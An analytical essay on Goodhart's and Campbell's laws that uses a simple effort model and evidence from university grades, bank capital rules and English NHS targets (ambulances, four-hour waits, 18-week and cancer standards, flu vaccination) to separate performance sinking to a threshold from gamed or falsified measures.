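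Richmond also cites academics who say that managers pressed them to give higher marks. There are many such reports, and some are probably true, but we can't use them to work out how much of the rise came from easier marking. The evidence on rules is stronger because anyone can redo the arithmetic. It also shows how grades can rise without anybody behaving badly. A university that adopts a more generous rule because its neighbour has one is protecting its own students. Once enough universities have done this, a student without a 2.1 looks worse than before, which gives universities a further reason to adopt generous rules.

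Richmond's remedy is to ration the grades. A national test in each subject would decide how many degrees of each class a university could award. Across the country, 10 per cent of students would get a first, 40 per cent a 2.1, 40 per cent a 2.2 and 10 per cent a third. Half would then have at least a 2.1, so knowing whether a student had reached that grade would again provide 1 bit of information. But a rationed grade could not show that a whole generation had learned more. If every student in the country, including the ten in the example, gained eight marks, the same five would get a 2.1.

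### A grade that is also a minimum threshold

UKSCQA says that students, employers and the public increasingly treat an upper degree as the threshold for a "good" one. An employer who checks only whether applicants have a 2.1 treats a 61 the same as a 69. The 2.1 is then both a measure and a minimum standard, so the examination case falls somewhere between the two ideas that share Goodhart's name.

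The grade distinguishes less between students when weaker ones rise to 60, even if the stronger ones work as hard as ever. Strathern's argument doesn't depend on performance falling to the minimum, as it would if a student capable of 68 worked out that 61 was enough and spent the spare time on something else. Some students surely do this, but Strathern does not say so.

The rise in firsts is some evidence against a general slide towards 60, since students who settle for a bare 2.1 don't get firsts. It isn't conclusive, because easier marking or more lenient rules could let a student do less work and still get a first. A first also rewards students for going beyond a 2.1, an incentive that the parcel firm's fastest depot lacked once head office paid nothing for speed beyond the limit.

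### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, described the problem of teaching to the test more directly than Goodhart, whom people often cite when they accuse schools of it. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed "pessimistic laws" about social indicators: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The second claim goes further than Strathern's remark about grades, because it implies that the teaching gets worse as well as the measure.

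Campbell's clearest example, in a paper reprinted in 2011, is an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. This was true, but most people still thought what they had done was a scandal.

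A test of this kind is a sample. Suppose a child knows 600 of the 1,000 words on a syllabus, and the test asks for 40 of them. She can expect to get about 24 right. If a contractor teaches her the 16 test words she doesn't know, she will score 40 out of 40, and anyone who takes the test as a fair sample will conclude that she knows all 1,000 words, when she knows only 616. A high score is then misleading even about an individual child, whereas a 2.1 honestly earned by nine students out of ten is still accurate for each of them.

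Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable under "normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lost this value once the scores became the goal. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though one of his comparisons is still suggestive. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently.

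Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell stated his law before Goodhart stated his. *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently*, a set of notes summarising Rodamar's case, lists conference talks by Campbell in May and October 1974, whereas Goodhart's papers date from July 1975. The 1976 printing of Campbell's paper confirms that he presented a version in Hungary in May 1974, but not that this version contained the law. *Teacher quality and pre/post tests* cites a printing from 1975, the same year as Goodhart's conference, so the case for Campbell depends largely on the talks. Manheim writes that Campbell "seems to have discovered the concept first", and *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes Goodhart's precedence as disputed.

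Campbell probably described the problem about a year before Goodhart, but neither was the first to notice it. Campbell cites a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures, and studies from the same decade of Soviet factories that distorted their production to meet official goals. The difference between what the two men described matters more than who came first. Manheim says Campbell saw people exploiting metrics, while Goodhart noticed that an inference broke down when the rules changed. The 2.1 does not quite fit either description, because it can stop distinguishing between students even if nobody exploits it and a mark of 60 means what it always did.

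### The performance paradox

In a closer match from research on organisations, Van Dooren and colleagues describe performance clustering around targets until the indicators "lose their ability to differentiate between high and low performers" (quoted in Brouselle, 2026, *Gaming and other behavioural effects*, a textbook chapter on monitoring). Meyer and Gupta named this the **performance paradox** in 1994. Van Dooren and colleagues prefer "performance target paradox" because they think the effect has to do with how organisations measure performance, not just with the fact that they pursue it.

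If a ministry wants hospitals to see 95 per cent of emergency patients on time, and their results range from 80 to 99 per cent, the results can cluster at 95 in several ways. The slower hospitals might hire more nurses, or they might raise their scores without improving care. According to Brouselle, some hospitals in Quebec did the latter when the health ministry began to monitor how long patients stayed in emergency rooms and how many stretchers were there. They put emergency patients in side rooms, which did not count as part of the emergency room, so the scores improved but the patients' situation did not. The best hospitals might notice that 99 per cent earns them nothing extra and let their results slip to 95.

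In each case the ministry ends up with a column of similar figures, and one year's figures alone can't show whether patients are better off. It would help to track the same hospitals from before the target was set to see whether those that started above 95 per cent came down, though somebody would still have to check the side rooms.

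## How performance falls to a minimum threshold

People held their performance down to a required level long before Goodhart stated his law. Nove (1958), in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, wrote that a "wise director" fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125, a line that Bevan and Hood quote. Soviet planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output. A director who made 125 tractors against a plan for 100 could expect a much higher target the next year, when he might be short of steel. If he made 105, he could report a success without raising the next target much.

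A story from studies of Soviet planning is now associated with Goodhart's law. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, describe a 1950s cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets a target in tons by making one enormous nail. This is measure failure, because the factory's tonnage no longer indicates the supply of useful nails. The wise director's figures may be accurate, but he produces less than he could.

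### The threshold effect

Statisticians later warned that results in British public services could crowd around targets. In *Performance indicators*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Bird, Cox and colleagues (2005) advised anyone setting a waiting-time limit to collect the full distribution of waits, to see whether they bunched at the cut-off. They also expected that publishing the share of pupils with at least five good exam passes would affect how schools treated borderline pupils. They did not suggest that people already exceeding a target would let their performance drop.

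Bevan and Hood did suggest this a year later, when they described the **threshold effect**, in which performance crowds towards a target from both sides. They list it as one of three kinds of gaming in the Soviet system. The others are the ratchet effect, which the wise director was guarding against, and output distortion, in which managers meet a target at the expense of something nobody measures.

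"Gaming" is an odd word for much of this. A slow hospital that speeds up is doing what the target was meant to encourage. When a fast hospital slows down, its figures are accurate and get worse, so it isn't using dubious means to make them look better. Slowing down counts as gaming only in Bevan and Hood's wider sense of the word. Hood and Piotrowska note that Goodhart's original statement did not use the word, which seems to have become common in this sense only in the early 2000s.

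It is unclear who first used Goodhart's name for performance falling to the minimum. Bevan and Hood quote his law in the paragraph before they define threshold effects, so the two are easy to confuse. Kay comes close to confusing them in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, a column from about 2012. He says Bevan and Hood showed Goodhart's law at work in the ambulance service, where many response times fell just inside an eight-minute limit. But he thinks staff may have altered the times or changed which calls they put first, and says there is no easy way to tell whether the service got better or worse. He is criticizing the measure more than claiming that standards sank.

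### A model of effort

A small model can show when somebody would let good performance drop. Suppose a manager chooses a level of performance *p*, which her superiors can measure accurately. Each unit of performance is worth *v* to her whether or not there is a target, perhaps because she takes pride in the service. Each extra unit also takes more effort than the last, so the total cost is *p*²/2. Finally, she gets a bonus *B* if *p* is at least *T*, the threshold. She therefore maximises

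*vp* − *p*²/2 + *B* (the last term only if *p* ≥ *T*)

With no bonus, her best choice is *p* = *v*, where one more unit would take as much effort as it is worth. Now let the threshold be 6 and the bonus 2.

Without the bonus, a manager with *v* = 5 would choose 5, for a total value of 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. With the bonus, she gets 30 − 18 + 2 = 14 at 6, so she moves up to 6. A manager with *v* = 2 would need so much extra effort to reach 6 that her total would be −4, so she stays at 2 and ignores the target. A manager with *v* = 8 already qualifies for the bonus at 8. She would keep it if she dropped to 6, but her total would fall from 34 to 32, so she stays at 8.

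The threshold alone therefore lowers nobody's performance. Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues (2026), in *Performance thresholds, effort and risk-taking*, reach the same conclusion from a similar model in which people also choose how much risk to take. In their experiment, 1,092 participants counted zeros in grids of zeros and ones, sometimes with an extra payment for reaching a threshold. Relatively high thresholds raised average effort, and a low one had little or no effect. Participants for whom the threshold was low compared with their usual performance tended, if anything, to work harder and take fewer risks to be sure of passing. But the payment was added to the ordinary returns to effort, so participants still gained from effort beyond the threshold.

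The manager with *v* = 8 might slow down if she had something better to do with her effort. Suppose it can now earn *w* = 3 per unit elsewhere, perhaps because her superiors have begun to reward a different service. She gives up 3 in earnings for each unit of performance, so she behaves as if *v* were 5. Without the threshold she would drop to 5, but the bonus is enough to keep her at 6. Anyone who saw her performance fall from 8 to 6 after the target came in would probably blame the target, although she would have fallen further without it.

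| *v* | *w* | Performance without the threshold | Performance with a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Raising performance to the threshold is worthwhile only if the gap between the threshold and the level the manager would otherwise choose is at most √(2*B*), which is 2 here. She therefore performs exactly at the threshold only if *v* − *w* is between 4 and 6. If other work pays 1 per unit, her performance falls only to 7, which is above the threshold. If it pays 5, her performance falls to 3 and she gives up the bonus. "Anything held to a minimum sinks to it" is thus too strong a claim even about people who care only about their own interests.

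In this model, performance falls to the minimum only if the manager gets no credit for exceeding it. If her superiors paid her 3 for every unit beyond 6, the payment would cancel out the attraction of the other work and she would go back to 8. She must also get some reward, such as money or rest, for using the surplus elsewhere, and she needs enough control over her results to land near the minimum.

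In the model, a threshold can lower performance when it replaces an existing reward, but not when it is added to one. Suppose 3 of the manager's *v* of 8 came from a payment for each unit of performance. If her superiors replaced this payment with the threshold bonus, her *v* would fall to 5 and her performance would drop from 8 to 6, even if she had no other work to turn to.

### Why most people leave a margin

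Few managers can control their results exactly. Bird and colleagues give the example of a class of 30 pupils and a target that at least 75 per cent of them reach a literacy standard. A teacher who wants to be 99 per cent sure of meeting it needs an expected pass rate close to 90 per cent. In a national year group of 600,000, chance largely averages out, so an expected rate of about 75.1 per cent would be enough. A small school with results well above the minimum may therefore only be trying to meet the minimum reliably.

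Grant, in *The Essential Economics of Threshold-Based Incentives*, builds this kind of uncertainty into a model of effort. In the notation above, suppose the manager aims at a level *a*, and her actual result differs from it by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, her chance of the bonus is Φ((*a* − *T*)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and she maximises

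(*v* − *w*)*a* − *a*²/2 + *B*Φ((*a* − *T*)/σ)

When σ is 0.5 and the bonus is 2, the manager whose *v* − *w* is 5 aims for about 6.3 and still misses the threshold about one time in four. If the bonus rises to 10, she aims for 6.9 and misses only about 4 per cent of the time. A bigger reward, or a harsher penalty for failure, therefore gives her a reason to aim further above the threshold. But if σ is 2 and the bonus is 2, she aims for only 5.4, because extra effort no longer makes much difference to her chances.

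Grant calls the effort of somebody who will probably pass anyway "precautionary". He studied runners trying to finish a hundred-mile race in under 24 hours and found that they behaved much as the theory predicts. Grant and Green, in *The Simple Economics of Thresholds*, tested five predictions about students' effort near the boundaries between letter grades at two universities, and the data contradicted all of them. Levitt found that offering American high-school pupils money for meeting a standard had modest effects overall but large ones among those on the threshold. These studies are better evidence about whether people try harder to reach a threshold than about whether those comfortably above it reduce their effort.

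### The ratchet effect

The wise director had another reason to hold back, because a good year would have made the next year's target harder to meet. Bevan and Hood define the **ratchet effect** as the tendency of central controllers to base next year's targets on last year's performance. This gives managers who expect to stay in their jobs a reason not to exceed their targets, whereas an ordinary threshold only gives them no reward for doing so.

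Suppose a manager has *v* = 7 this year but expects *v* = 5 next year, perhaps because she will have fewer staff she enjoys working with. This year's threshold is 6, and next year's will be whatever she achieves now. If she performs at 7, as she would like, she would have to reach 7 again next year to get the bonus, and the extra effort would cancel out the bonus's value. If she stops at 6, she loses 0.5 this year but gains 1.5 next year. She therefore stops at 6, although she has no other use for her effort.

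Bird and colleagues criticise a rule that each year's performance must beat both the previous target and the previous result. Under this rule, even someone whose underlying performance is steady will eventually fail. In the tenth year, she would have to beat all nine of her earlier results, and if her results vary only by luck, her chance of doing so is at best one in ten.

One way to avoid the ratchet is to set everybody the same target, whatever they achieved before. But the best performers can then do much worse and still meet it. Targets based on each performer's own record leave less room for this, but they bring back the penalty for doing well. Bevan and Hood conclude that attempts to limit one effect tend to make the other worse.

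Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports a study by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill, which found that trust helps to keep employees working hard after they have reached their targets. The article gives the example of an accountant who could close the month's books in 10 hours but worries that 10 hours will become the new target. She may finish early if she trusts her boss not to use this against her, though Soviet directors presumably had less reason for such trust.

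### When a target weakens the motive

So far we have assumed that introducing a target does not change *v*. Julian Le Grand, whom Bevan and Hood cite, argues that targets can turn "knights" into "knaves" by rewarding whoever produces the right numbers, even if they neglect everything else. Bevan and Hood add that honest managers may learn that not gaming the system puts them at a disadvantage, and start gaming it. A manager who used to ask what her patients needed might begin to ask only what the target requires.

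In the model, if the target reduces *v* from 8 to 5, performance drops to 6 even when effort earns nothing elsewhere. Here the target causes the decline, whereas in the earlier example it limited a decline that had another cause. Performance figures alone don't show which case applies, because the manager's choice depends only on *v* − *w*. If the target were removed, a manager with well-paid work elsewhere would drop from 6 to 5, while one whose motive the target had weakened might recover, if the damage was not permanent.

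### Bank capital

One rule in bank regulation provides examples of both readings of Goodhart's law. A bank's **capital** is, roughly, the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. International rules require capital to equal at least a set percentage of the bank's **risk-weighted assets**, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more.

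Suppose a bank's capital must be at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. One bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and capital of 120, a ratio of 12 per cent. Its profit of 12 is a 10 per cent return on its shareholders' money. If it borrows 30 at 4 per cent interest and uses the loan to buy back shares, its profit falls to 10.8, but its capital falls to 90, so its return rises to 12 per cent. Its capital ratio falls towards the minimum, to 9 per cent. The new ratio is accurate, and the bank can absorb less in losses than before.

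Another bank has capital of 70 and the same assets, so its ratio is 7 per cent, which is too low. It repackages some of its loans into a form that the rules treat as safer, although it could lose just as much on them. This cuts its risk-weighted assets to 800 and raises its ratio to 8.75 per cent. This is measure failure, because the two banks now report almost the same ratio even though one can absorb losses of 90 and the other only 70.

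Goodhart himself has described both responses. In his City AM article *A leading economist's view on how to manage financial regulation* (about 2012), he explains that bank managers answer to shareholders and so focus on return on equity, which capital requirements make harder to raise. The managers therefore lowered the quality of what counted as capital, borrowed more relative to risk-weighted assets, and reduced their buffer above the required minimum. Lower-quality capital and extra borrowing made the ratio a worse guide to safety, while the smaller buffer was a real decline towards the threshold. Goodhart does not mention his own law in the article.

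Writers who apply the law to banks usually mean that the measure fails. In an example from AI alignment researchers, a regulator requires capital reserves of 3 per cent, and accountants rearrange the balance sheet to maximise reserves as the rule defines them. The reported figure is then a much worse guide to the bank's stability. But a bank with genuine reserves of 5 per cent could also pay out 2 percentage points and still comply honestly. And if nothing rewards a figure above 3 per cent, the accountants can stop rearranging once they reach it.

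Kay cites Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England as evidence that measures fail when they become targets. Haldane found that before the 2008 crisis the risk-weighted ratio did not help predict which banks would fail, whereas a simple leverage ratio, which makes no adjustment for risk, did. Kay attributes this to the risk-weighted ratio being a regulatory target when the leverage ratio was not. This is suggestive, but the risk weights might also have been poor estimates of risk to begin with. GlobalCapital's *If you're going to fudge bank capital, fudge it right* similarly complains that Europe's later minimum of 9 per cent lost some of its regulatory use once it became a public target.

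The evidence on how close banks run to the minimum is less clear. Goodhart gives no figures for the buffers he says banks reduced. In her 2022 speech *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*, Saporta described nearly the opposite problem. If banks believe they cannot use their buffers in a downturn and must stay well above the minimum, she said, they will cut lending or sell assets in a hurry to do so. Both accounts may be right. Shareholders' demand for higher returns gives a bank a reason to hold less capital in good times, but the bank also has reason to keep a margin, because losses are uncertain and a breach is very costly. For the same reason, the manager in the model with a bonus of 10 aimed further above the line than the manager with a bonus of 2.

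A required minimum cannot serve as a buffer. IFR reports that Goodhart used a story in 2008 to illustrate this problem with a similar rule for banks' easily sold assets. A traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds a taxi, but the driver refuses to take him because a local bylaw requires one taxi to be there at all times.

In *Ratio controls need reconsideration*, Goodhart (2013) proposes to remedy this with two capital levels instead of one. Officials would remove a bank's managers and shareholders if its capital fell below the lower level. Between the two levels, sanctions would become more severe as capital fell, starting with charges and going on to limits on dividends and bonuses. Each extra bit of capital in that range would reduce the sanctions, so the bank would have less reason to run down to the lower level. Above the upper level, it would again gain nothing from regulators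 for holding more, and might settle just above that level.

Regulators still disagree about how to arrange the layers of capital above the minimum. In *Bufferati*, Woods suggests a much simpler system with a single buffer that regulators could release in bad times. In December 2025 the European Central Bank proposed merging two of its existing buffers into one. The Veblen Institute, an advocacy group, objects that this would make the system harder to use. It would rather replace the risk-weighted ratio, because that ratio depends on internal models that banks can manipulate. A releasable buffer affects how much real capital banks keep above the minimum, whereas dropping the internal models would make it harder for a bank to look safer than it is.

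## Telling sinking standards from cheating in hospitals and schools

Hospitals' results can cluster just inside a threshold because slow hospitals have sped up, fast ones have slowed down, or someone has changed the records. Hospitals may also have rushed through patients who were close to the time limit and left others waiting longer.

### What each explanation predicts

To tell sinking standards from cheating, we need the whole distribution of results from before and after the target, not just the part near the threshold. It also helps to have a measurement from someone with no stake in the result, such as a survey of patients. Figures from a place without the target are useful too, because performance might have changed anyway.

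| Explanation | Results well short of the threshold | Results just short of it | Results well beyond it | An independent measurement | Places without the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement from below | Rise, at least partly | Rise to the threshold | Stay the same | Also rises | No similar rise |
| Decline from above | Stay the same | Stay the same | Fall towards the threshold | Also falls | No similar fall |
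| Effort moved to borderline cases | Stay the same or fall | Rise to the threshold | Stay the same or fall | Rises for borderline cases only | No similar shift |
| Altered records | Stay the same | Jump over the threshold and leave a gap | Stay the same | Does not rise | No gap |

Standards are sinking to the minimum when hospitals or schools that performed above it get worse. If they alter their records, the measure has failed. It has usually also failed if they shift effort to borderline cases, because a figure that rises thanks only to those cases no longer reflects how everyone is doing.

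Pile-ups can also occur at two levels, because a time limit applies to each patient and a required percentage applies to each hospital. Patients' waits may bunch just under four hours even if hospitals' percentages are widely spread, and the reverse can happen too.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Most missed it for several years. From 2002 the government included the target in its annual star ratings, which gave each health service organisation zero to three stars. Newspapers reported the ratings widely, and after the first hospital ratings, in 2001, six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals had no stars lost their jobs.

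Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, give these figures for the share of category A calls that services reached in time:

| Year | Services meeting the target | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 of 32 | 42% | 87% |
| 2001–02 | 13 of 31 | 57% | 88% |
| 2002–03 | 17 of 31 | 67% | 86% |
| 2003–04 | 22 of 31 | 56% | 87% |
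| 2004–05 | 26 of 31 | 68% | 88% |

Bevan and Hood saw a threshold effect in the figures for 2002–03, with services trying to meet 75 per cent but not to exceed it. The longer record shows little sign that services already above 75 per cent fell towards it. Over five years the highest share hardly changed, while the number of services above 75 per cent rose from 3 to 26. The highest share may belong to a different service each year, and the table would not show if a service slipped from 80 per cent to 76. But only three services were above 75 per cent at the start, so hardly any could have fallen to that level.

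That leaves real improvement, moved effort and altered records, and there is evidence of all three. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a regulator, found that about a third of services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Normally the number of responses declines unevenly as the times get longer, with no sudden drop at any particular minute. Where the inspectors saw a sudden drop at eight minutes, they fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it over the next minute, and compared the prediction with the records. If the line predicted 300 calls between 8:01 and 9:00 and the records contained 180, the service had probably changed the times of about 120 calls.

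The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's performance by at most 6 per cent, whereas some services had gained up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin reasonably conclude that much of the improvement was real, but the test detects only changes to recorded times. Services also started the clock at different moments and decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A. The share they put there ranged from under 10 per cent of emergency calls to over 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to how fast the ambulance had been. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but in 2006 government auditors found that six of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had recategorised calls afterwards. In Wiltshire, control room staff changed the times of nearly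 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors had named the service as one of the worst offenders.

Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and the share that services reached within eight minutes barely changed. Their looser standard, 14 minutes in towns and 19 in the country, counted for less in the ratings, and the number of services meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 7 in 2004–05. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the country to the towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. If so, the times in the towns were accurate, but people in the country waited longer.

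Wales had the same 75 per cent target but no star ratings. Its ambulance service never met the target, so the government set easier interim targets of 65 and then 60 per cent, which the service also missed. Differences in definition don't explain this, because auditors found that the English categories would have given Wales only 0.6 per cent more category A calls. Scotland also reached less than 60 per cent of such calls in time, and Northern Ireland 51 per cent in 2005–06. Since Wales had a target too, the comparison with England concerns the effect of adding public shaming to a target, rather than the effect of having one. The English rise is hard to attribute to better vehicles or radios, because every service was acquiring them. The ambulance data support the view that services below the target really improved, although false records inflated the gains and moving effort away from other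 patients probably contributed to them.

### Emergency departments and waiting lists

English hospitals also had to deal with emergency department patients within four hours. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer than that, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were coming. A national survey of patients provided an independent measurement. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, officially dealt with 90 per cent of patients in time, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with within four hours. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure was 77 per cent.

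Patients may not remember exactly how long they waited, but if the survey is roughly right, performance improved by about 8 percentage points and the official figures still overstated its level by almost 20. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when waits were measured, and that some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls, which made it harder for the ambulance service to meet its own target.

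Waits within individual departments also peaked at four hours. *Saving lives by tying hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimates that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent. It also finds that doctors responded to the limit by admitting more patients to hospital, at some expense. The target therefore distorted decisions but also brought a large benefit, which nobody could have detected from the peak at four hours.

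At the end of March 2003, hardly anyone in England had officially waited more than a year for admission for a planned operation, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Some of the English figures were false. National auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and later spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three. One large hospital's records were probably correct, but the harm there was worse. It met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

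Bevan and Hood admitted in 2006 that they did not know how much of the improvement was genuine. Later work is more favourable. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland and found that English targets shortened waits without diverting effort from less closely monitored care or worsening patients' health. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, adds that Scotland matched England's performance after it began to hold its own hospitals to account more strictly. It argues that targets with sanctions work if they measure something important and hard to manipulate, such as ambulance response times. Given what happened in Wiltshire, that seems optimistic. But even if some records were dishonest, the case for these targets holds if waits fell by more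 than the cheating can explain, and they probably did.

### The 18-week standard

Under a later English standard, introduced in 2012 for hospital treatment in general, at least 92 per cent of the people on a trust's waiting list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. In *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023) examined monthly figures from 128 to 139 general hospital trusts from January 2016 to September 2021. They fitted one curve to the results below the threshold and another to those above it, then tested whether the two curves meet. The curves will not meet if far more trusts report 92 per cent than 91.

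In every financial year up to 2019–20 there was a large spike at 92 per cent, followed by a sharp drop. In 2017–18 the government stopped fining trusts for missing the standard, but the spike shrank only a little. It disappeared in the pandemic, when the median trust's figure fell to 64 per cent and almost no trust could reach the standard.

In the data, the number of trusts tails off at percentages above 92. This doesn't show that any one trust's activity tailed off, though the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Activity focused on meeting minimum requirement, after which it tails off* (2023), makes it sound as if trusts fell to the minimum. The figures begin more than three years after the standard did, so they can't show whether trusts that were once well above it came down. Every year some trusts still reported 99 or 100 per cent. In *Targets*, an editorial on the study, Edwards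 and Black (2023) write that hospitals doing better than a target "may allow their performance to slip back". They offer this as a possibility, not a finding, and they accept that targets can be effective.

The spike does suggest that some trusts chose patients with the threshold in mind. If a trust has 1,000 people on its list and 920 of them have waited less than 18 weeks, it is exactly at 92 per cent. If it treats somebody who has waited 5 weeks, 919 of the remaining 999 are inside the limit, which is 91.99 per cent, and the trust fails. If it instead treats somebody who has waited 19 weeks, the figure rises to 92.09 per cent, and it would rise by just as much if that person had waited 50. People who have already passed 18 weeks count against the trust for as long as they stay on the list, so Quinn and colleagues are not quite right to say that the target gives no encouragement to treat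 them. But the standard gives no reason to treat the longest waits first, and it penalises a trust at the threshold for treating an urgent patient who has only just joined the list.

The median trust's figure fell from 92 per cent in 2015–16 to 85 per cent in 2019–20, so some of the trusts in the spike may have been resisting a general decline, like the manager in the model of effort who would have slackened further without the bonus. Quinn and colleagues' data are evidence that trusts responded to the threshold, through effort, choice of patients or reporting, but they can't show that the threshold made any trust do worse.

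Hospitals have since fallen far below the 18-week standard. In December 2024, 7.5 million patients in England were waiting, more than two fifths of them for over 18 weeks, according to *Referral to treatment times in the National Health Service of England*. Kirby (2026) reports in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* that by October 2026 about 65 per cent of waits were under 18 weeks, and the health service had not met the standard for around a decade. The government has pledged to restore the standard by July 2029. In *Two years down, three to go* (2026), the Health Foundation expects that if recent trends continue, 92 per cent of patients will be treated within 35 weeks by then, rather than the 18 weeks the standard requires. The Institute for Government finds in *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) that performance has stabilised, but also thinks the government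 is unlikely to reach its goals.

In this record, performance fell below the minimum, which doesn't fit the idea that it sinks to the minimum and stays there. Few hospitals now have a realistic chance of reaching the threshold, so it gives them little reason to try harder.

### Cancer waits that stayed above the line

Cancer care is a better place to look for performance falling toward a standard, because the records are longer and most trusts started above the standard. Quinn, Bird and Lilford (2024), in *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service*, tested three standards using figures from April 2010 to January 2023.

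| Standard | Required share | Median trust, 2010–11 | Median trust, 2016–17 | Median trust, 2019–20 | Years with clear evidence of a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist within 2 weeks of referral | 93% | 96% | 96% | 94% | 3 of 13 |
| Start treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat | 96% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 3 of 13 |
| Start treatment within 62 days of referral | 85% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 13 of 13 |

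For the 31-day standard, the median trust did not sink to the required 96 per cent. It stayed 2 or 3 percentage points above it for a decade, although nothing in the standard rewarded it for doing so. The median for the two-week standard followed a similar pattern until just before the pandemic. The median for the 62-day standard fell to exactly the required 85 per cent and stayed there for three years, as sinking to the minimum would predict, but then it kept falling and was 64 per cent by 2022–23. That looks more like a service under growing strain, with some trusts managing to stay at the threshold for a while. Quinn and colleagues conclude that threshold effects are "not inevitable".

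Caution may explain part of the margin on the 31-day standard. Suppose a trust starts treatment for 50 cancer patients a month. It meets the 96 per cent standard if no more than two are treated late. If each patient has a 4 per cent chance of being treated late, the trust will miss the standard about one month in three, compared with about one month in seventy if the chance is 1 per cent. A trust that cares only about meeting the standard could therefore still aim for 99 per cent.

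A standard can hold while care gets worse for patients it doesn't cover. In interviews for *Rapid diagnostic pathways for suspected colorectal cancer*, family doctors and specialists said that meeting the two-week standard had lengthened waits for people outside it. One surgeon described delays of months. These are impressions, not measurements, but we would expect to hear them if hospitals had moved effort to the patients covered by the target.

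### A target that moved down

The closest thing to a test of whether performance above a target sinks towards it comes from flu vaccination of hospital staff. From the winter of 2016–17, English trusts received a payment, typically between £1 million and £2 million, if they vaccinated enough of their frontline staff. The required share was 75 per cent in the first winter, then 70, 75 and 80. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* (Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues, 2021) compared these four winters with the previous four, when 70 per cent was only a recommendation.

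None of the earlier winters had a spike at 70 per cent. Once money depended on the target, a spike appeared every year, and it moved up and down with the target. It also appeared late in the season. For each month, Liaqat and colleagues divided the rise in a trust's vaccination rate by the rise it still needed to reach the target. A trust that went from 72 to 75 per cent against a target of 75 would score 1. Between January and February, most trusts either vaccinated almost nobody or scored just above 1.

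In 2016–17, 21 trusts finished no more than 2 percentage points above the 75 per cent target. The next winter the target fell to 70 per cent, and nine of those 21 (43 per cent) finished no more than 2 points above it, so their rates had dropped by between 3 and 7 points. Only 30 of all 129 trusts (23 per cent) finished in that range. This is evidence that some trusts reported lower rates once a lower rate was enough to meet the target.

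Nevertheless, this isn't evidence that the target made the trusts worse than they would have been without one. The median trust vaccinated between 46 and 58 per cent of its staff in the four winters before the payments, and between 71 and 80 per cent in the four winters with them. Trusts that dropped from 76 to 71 per cent were probably still well above their old level. Some trusts also went well beyond the target. In the winter when the target was lower, the median trust reached 70.8 per cent but the best reached 92.3, as *Randomised controlled trial of a theory-based intervention to prompt front-line staff* notes.

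Altered records could also produce some of this pattern, since trusts had some freedom in deciding who counted as frontline staff. Liaqat and colleagues can't distinguish altered records from vaccination campaigns that stopped once a trust had qualified for payment, but they point out that hospitals would have had little reason to hide vaccinations they had already given. The data support real improvement among trusts that started below the threshold, which did just enough to get paid, perhaps with some false reporting. The data also support a limited kind of decline, in which performance raised by a threshold falls when the threshold is lowered.

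### Pupils on the border of a pass

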